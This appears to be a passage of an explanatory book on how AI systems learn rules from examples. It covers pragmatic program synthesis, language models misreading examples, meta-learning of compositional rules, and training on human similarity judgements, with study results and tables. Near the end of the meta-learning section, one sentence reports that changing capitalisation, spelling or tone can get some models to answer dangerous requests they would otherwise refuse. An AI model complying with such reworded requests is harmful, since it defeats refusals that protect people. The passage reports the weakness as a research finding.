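In *program synthesis*, software writes a program from a description of what it should do, often a few examples. Excel's FlashFill feature can infer from "Gordon Freeman" → "G" that the user wants first initials. *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (Pu, Ellis and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar system's mistake. Given "Richard Feynman" → "Mr Feynman", the system took the "r" in "Mr" from "Richard", so it turned "Stephen Wolfram" into "Ms Wolfram".

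Developers usually deal with such mistakes by adding preferences for some programs over others. Pu and colleagues instead built a synthesiser on the assumption that the user chose the examples to be informative. In a small example, the synthesiser has to identify an unbroken line in a row of four cells, and the user reveals that the second and third cells are filled. Four lines fit. A synthesiser that takes the examples literally gives each line a probability of 25%. Theirs slightly favours the line that most people would infer, which covers just those two cells, giving it 31% and the others between 19% and 28%.

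The researchers then asked 48 people to describe ten of 17,976 possible patterns on a 7-by-7 grid to two "robots", one literal and one pragmatic, by placing symbols one at a time until the robot reproduced the pattern. People needed 2.8 fewer symbols on average with the pragmatic robot (95% confidence interval 2.35 to 3.22), and 77% found it easier to work with. Many marked the corners of a pattern and expected the robot to infer its size. This worked with the pragmatic robot, but with the literal one they also had to mark cells outside the pattern.

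Vaithilingam, Pu and Glassman (2023), in *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis*, repeated the comparison with regular expressions, which are search patterns for text. Thirty people tried to convey patterns of 0s and 1s. Half of them could give only strings that matched the pattern, and the other half could also give strings that didn't. Each group attempted 60 tasks with each synthesiser:

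| Examples allowed | Literal synthesiser succeeded | Pragmatic synthesiser succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Matching strings only | 29 of 60 | 57 of 60 |
| Matching and non-matching strings | 58 of 60 | 59 of 60 |

This experiment parallels the example of 30, 80 and 35. Giving the literal synthesiser non-matching strings nearly eliminated its failures, but people found such strings hard to think of. People also needed more examples with the literal synthesiser, a median of five per task compared with two. It chose at random among the patterns that fitted, so a commercial product with well-designed rules for choosing among them would probably have done better.

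Both experiments used small sets of programs because the calculation compares every program with every possible example. In *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers*, Vaduguru, Fried and Pu (2023) avoided this exhaustive comparison by using two neural networks. One network proposed examples for a pattern, and the other guessed patterns from them. The researchers kept the examples that best distinguished the right pattern from other patterns and trained both networks on them.

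Eleven people then conveyed more realistic patterns, using up to ten examples for each. The network trained this way identified 66% of them, compared with 43% for one trained on random examples. A network fine-tuned on examples that people had written for 400 patterns identified 59%, which is not clearly different from 66% in a study of this size. One user gave the string "4" followed by a long row of As. The network trained on random examples guessed "4 and at least one A", while the one trained this way correctly guessed "4 and at least two As", presumably because someone who wanted to allow "4A" would have shown it.

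*Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings* (Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues, 2024) describes a faster method. It uses the slow calculation in advance to produce a single ranking of all the programs. A fast literal synthesiser then finds the programs that fit the examples, and the method picks the highest-ranked one. This was orders of magnitude faster than the slow calculation, and still more accurate with people than a literal synthesiser alone.

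### Examples that a language model will use correctly

A general-purpose language model may not treat examples as deliberate hints. In the study by Vaduguru and colleagues, GPT-3.5 identified only 7% of the patterns. However, people had chosen the examples it received in response to the other systems' guesses, which put it at a disadvantage. It is also now an old model.

A model can misread an instruction even when an example shows which reading is right. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) describes a programming task whose instruction could mean deleting all copies of any repeated connection, or keeping the first copy and deleting the rest. For the list AB, AB, CD, the first reading leaves only CD and the second leaves AB and CD. The task included an example that showed which reading was right, but every program the model wrote followed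 the wrong one and failed the example. It is therefore worth running a model's program on the original examples before testing it on new ones, and rewording the instruction if the program fails.

A learner can also misjudge whether an example fits a rule. Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo (2026) studied this in *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors*, using GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, at its minimum reasoning effort. They first asked it many times whether 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 divided each number from 1 to 1,000, and recorded how often it was wrong. They then used single numbers to teach it one of five rules, such as "multiples of 7". Each number fit only one of the five rules.

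With numbers whose divisors the model rarely got wrong, it chose the wrong rule less than 10% of the time, and often never. With numbers chosen without regard to this, the error rate was often above 50% and sometimes 100%. The prompt listed the five possible divisors, so the experiment tested arithmetic more than inventing rules. Stronger models also make almost no mistakes of this kind. But people may have made the same kind of mistake with 66 and 78 in the number game, and 6 and 60 would probably have been clearer examples of "multiples of 6".

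Language models may be better at choosing examples than at interpreting them. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (2026) asked models to teach a learner by choosing which connections in a network to reveal. Most scored highly, and their choices were closest to those of an ideal teacher who works out what the learner doesn't yet know. Prompting them to reason about the learner first did not reliably improve their choices, even when the reasoning was sensible. A person could therefore ask a model to suggest examples for a rule, though this result comes from only one kind of task.

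### Asking for the rule and a deciding case

Language models often choose one reading of an ambiguous request without mentioning any others, according to *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025). A clarifying question resolves the ambiguity but takes another round of conversation. An answer that covers several readings avoids the extra round, but tends to be long and to leave out what the readings are.

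With examples, a person can ask for the readings directly. The model states its rule, lists other rules that fit, and proposes new cases on which they disagree. The person then only has to say whether each case belongs. After 30 and 80, the list might look like this:

| Possible rule | Is 35 a member? | Is 32 a member? |
|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 10 | No | No |
| Multiples of 5 | Yes | No |
| Even numbers | No | Yes |
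| Numbers from 30 to 80 | Yes | Yes |

Two answers are enough to identify any of the four rules, because each case halves the number of rules left. If every case did so, 20 answers would distinguish about a million rules. Asking about 90 would be less useful, since only "numbers from 30 to 80" excludes it. The request should explicitly ask for cases where the rules disagree, because Jhaveri and colleagues found that a model testing its own guess will mostly propose cases that fit that guess.

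This procedure is also easier for the person than inventing a counterexample. The users who struggled to think of non-matching strings would only have had to judge strings that a model proposed.

The procedure fails if the intended rule isn't on the list. GPT-4o often missed the true rule in list-function tasks, so the person should read the list and add any missing rule. The person should also check that the model follows the agreed rule, by starting a new conversation with only the original examples and giving it more deciding cases. If its answers don't follow the rule, the person can add the rule to the prompt and test again.

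The list is still useful once the model is in use. If two rules remain on it, software can apply both to each new case and send a person only the cases where the rules give different results. This would catch some confident mistakes that would be missed if the software sent only the cases where the model had low confidence. None of the studies described here tested the whole procedure, so they don't show how many mistakes it prevents.

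### Practice at combining familiar parts

Someone has to choose better examples for each new task, but training can change how a model uses any examples it is given. One target for such training is *compositionality*, the ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts. Anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". In the 1980s the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks lacked this ability and so could not explain human thought. Griffiths and colleagues point out that training a network on perfectly systematic data doesn't solve the problem by itself.

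In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported more success with *meta-learning*, which means training a network on many small learning problems so that it gets better at learning. Their method works in rounds, and each round has its own miniature language. With invented words, one round might go as follows:

1. The network receives a few phrases with their meanings. "Mip" means a circle, "tol" means a triangle, and "mip ka" means three circles.
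2. It has to give the meaning of a new phrase, "tol ka".
3. Training adjusts its parameters to make the right answer, three triangles, more likely.
4. The next round gives the words new meanings. "Tol" might now mean a square, and "ka" might mean "twice".

Working out each word's meaning from the examples and then combining the meanings helps the network in every round, while memorising that "ka" means "three times" doesn't, because the meaning soon changes. After training, the researchers fix the parameters and test the network on a language that wasn't in its training data, so it has to learn the new words from the examples alone.

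Lake and Baroni gave 25 people a similar task with invented words. The people and the network each gave the answer that strictly followed the rules about four times out of five. People's other answers often came from simple strategies, such as treating each word as the name of one symbol. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that imitating people in such tasks often means not following the rules perfectly, and that networks trained this way capture the variety in people's answers better than purely rule-based models do.

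The main limitation is that the network improves at the kind of generalisation it has practised. Lake and Baroni's network failed when the correct output was longer than any it had produced in training. Griffiths and colleagues cite other research in which practice on a suitable range of artificial languages did help networks with longer sequences. That supports the method, but someone still has to anticipate what the network will need and design practice for it. In both cases, the researchers generated the practice problems from explicit rules they had written.

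Large language models get broader practice from varied text, and they can combine ideas that probably didn't appear together in their training data. But a person would recognise the same dangerous request despite a change in capital letters, spelling or tone, whereas Griffiths and colleagues note that such a change can lead some models to answer a request they would otherwise refuse.

### Training on human judgements of similarity

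While meta-learning gives a network practice at using rules, another approach changes which things it treats as similar, and therefore which rules it tends to infer. *Representational alignment* is the degree to which a model and people treat the same things as similar. In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) measure it with questions of the form "is *a* closer to *b* than to *c*?" People answer by judgement, and the model's answer is computed from the distances between its internal representations of the three items. Alignment is the share of questions on which the two answers agree. For *n* pictures there are *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/2 such questions, or 485,100 for 100 pictures, so researchers usually collect only a sample.

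In 2025 Muttenthaler and colleagues used judgements of this kind to retrain image models. People had looked at three pictures at a time and picked the odd one out. Someone who sees a cat, a dog and a lorry and picks the lorry has judged the cat and the dog to be the most alike. Even millions of such choices cover only a small part of what a large model processes, so the researchers first adjusted one model to predict people's choices. They then had it judge a much larger set of pictures and trained other models to reproduce its judgements.

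After this training, the models' representations more closely followed the broad categories people use, such as animals or vehicles. The models also got better at matching new human judgements, learning new categories from very few examples, and handling pictures unlike those in their original training data. This is stronger evidence that human-like similarity helps than a comparison of existing models would be, because the researchers changed the models' alignment and then measured the results. But most of the judgements used in training came from a model that imitated people, so the other models could have learned its mistakes.

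### Why a little more alignment may not help

Sucholutsky and Griffiths argue that the benefit doesn't rise steadily with alignment. In their theory, Alice sees a new object and describes it to Bob by answering questions about which known objects it most resembles. If Bob sees similarities differently, some of her answers are wrong from his point of view. When a share ε of them are wrong, each answer carries only this much usable information, in bits:

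C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

The number of answers Bob needs is proportional to 1/C. If he and Alice agree on 90% of comparisons, he needs about 1.9 times as many answers as with perfect agreement, and if they agree on 70%, he needs about 8.4 times as many. At 50%, he learns nothing from her answers. Below 50%, they become useful again because he can assume the opposite of what she says. At 10% agreement, he needs about 1.9 times as many, the same as at 90%. Plotting the ease of learning against alignment therefore gives a U shape.

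To test this, the researchers compared 491 image models with more than 425,000 human similarity judgements. Both the most and the least human-like models learned new categories from a few examples better than those in between. The same pattern appeared on unusual pictures. These are the average accuracies of the five models with the highest, middle and lowest alignment on one of the study's three measures:

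| Pictures | Highest alignment | Middle | Lowest alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that fool most networks | 60% | 10% | 31% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 62% | 39% | 51% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48% | 27% | 38% |

Each average covers only five models and doesn't adjust for how good the models are in general. After that adjustment, models further from average alignment still tended to be more accurate on these pictures, but the correlations were only 0.11 to 0.24. Alignment could predict about 20% of the variation between models in learning a category from a single example.

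The theory may not be the right explanation for the left side of the U. It puts the lowest point at 50% agreement, where answers are no better than coin tosses, but the analysis measured each model's distance from the average model, which may not be at 50%. Bob also benefits from very low agreement only if he knows to reverse Alice's answers, and the models were not told to do this. The good results at low alignment may partly reflect particular model designs. For example, all the models of one type, BEiT, had very low alignment and learned well from few examples.

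High alignment with people was associated with the best results throughout, so the practical advice holds whatever the explanation. But developers shouldn't assume that a model very unlike people will learn better if they make it slightly more human-like.

The benefit also depends on the subject. The researchers measured alignment on pictures of everyday things such as animals. That alignment was less closely related to learning about small grey pictures of clothes, and less still to learning handwritten digits. In areas such as protein folding and drug design, where human ideas of similarity are little help, Sucholutsky and Griffiths recommend aligning a model with the relevant physical or mathematical laws.

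### When a model should resemble people

A model that shares people's concepts is easier to instruct because it needs fewer examples to learn a rule. It should also be easier to predict, since people expect a model to find the same things difficult as they do, and they would be right more often if it generalised as they do. People checking its work can understand its mistakes, and an instruction such as "treat similar cases alike" means roughly the same thing to them and the model.

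Ilievski and colleagues argue that a team doesn't need a model to reach its conclusions the way people do, as long as those conclusions match human concepts. The model can then use methods that people can't. But its conclusions have to match on cases where the intended rule and its alternatives give different answers, such as 35, and not only on past cases.

Resemblance also has a cost when it extends to mistakes. Suppose a person gets 800 of 1,000 cases right and can work with either of two models. One is less accurate but makes errors unrelated to the person's, and the other has become more accurate and more human-like through training. The numbers are invented, but they follow from the formula for correlated errors used earlier:

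| | Unlike model | Human-like model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers alone | 900 | 920 |
| Correlation with the person's errors | 0 | 0.4 |
| Model's errors that the person gets right | 80 | 21 |
| Right answers with perfect selection | 980 | 941 |
| Right answers if the team gains a quarter of the possible corrections | 920 | 925 |

The model that generalises less like people is the better partner only if the team makes more than about a third of the possible corrections, after subtracting any right answers it overturns. The endoscopists described earlier gained about a third of what was possible from their AI tool's advice, and many teams gain less. A team that is poor at choosing between the person's answer and the model's does better with the human-like model, because its higher accuracy helps more than the other model's different errors would.

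A human-like model might also help a team select better, if people can more easily tell where it will fail. That would increase the model's advantage, but the alignment studies described here tested models on their own, so they don't show whether it happens. To measure the trade-off, researchers would need to give people versions of a model trained to different degrees of alignment, and record both the correlation between errors and the share of corrections each team makes.

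Separating what a model should identify from the evidence it uses may preserve much of both benefits. "Pneumonia" needs to refer to the same condition for a radiologist and a network, but the network is more useful if it can detect signs in the lungs that the radiologist misses. The network that relied on hospital markers also used different evidence from a radiologist, but that evidence was useless for patients at other hospitals. Developers can tell these cases apart by testing the network on X-rays in which the unfamiliar sign and a hospital's usual markers no longer occur together.
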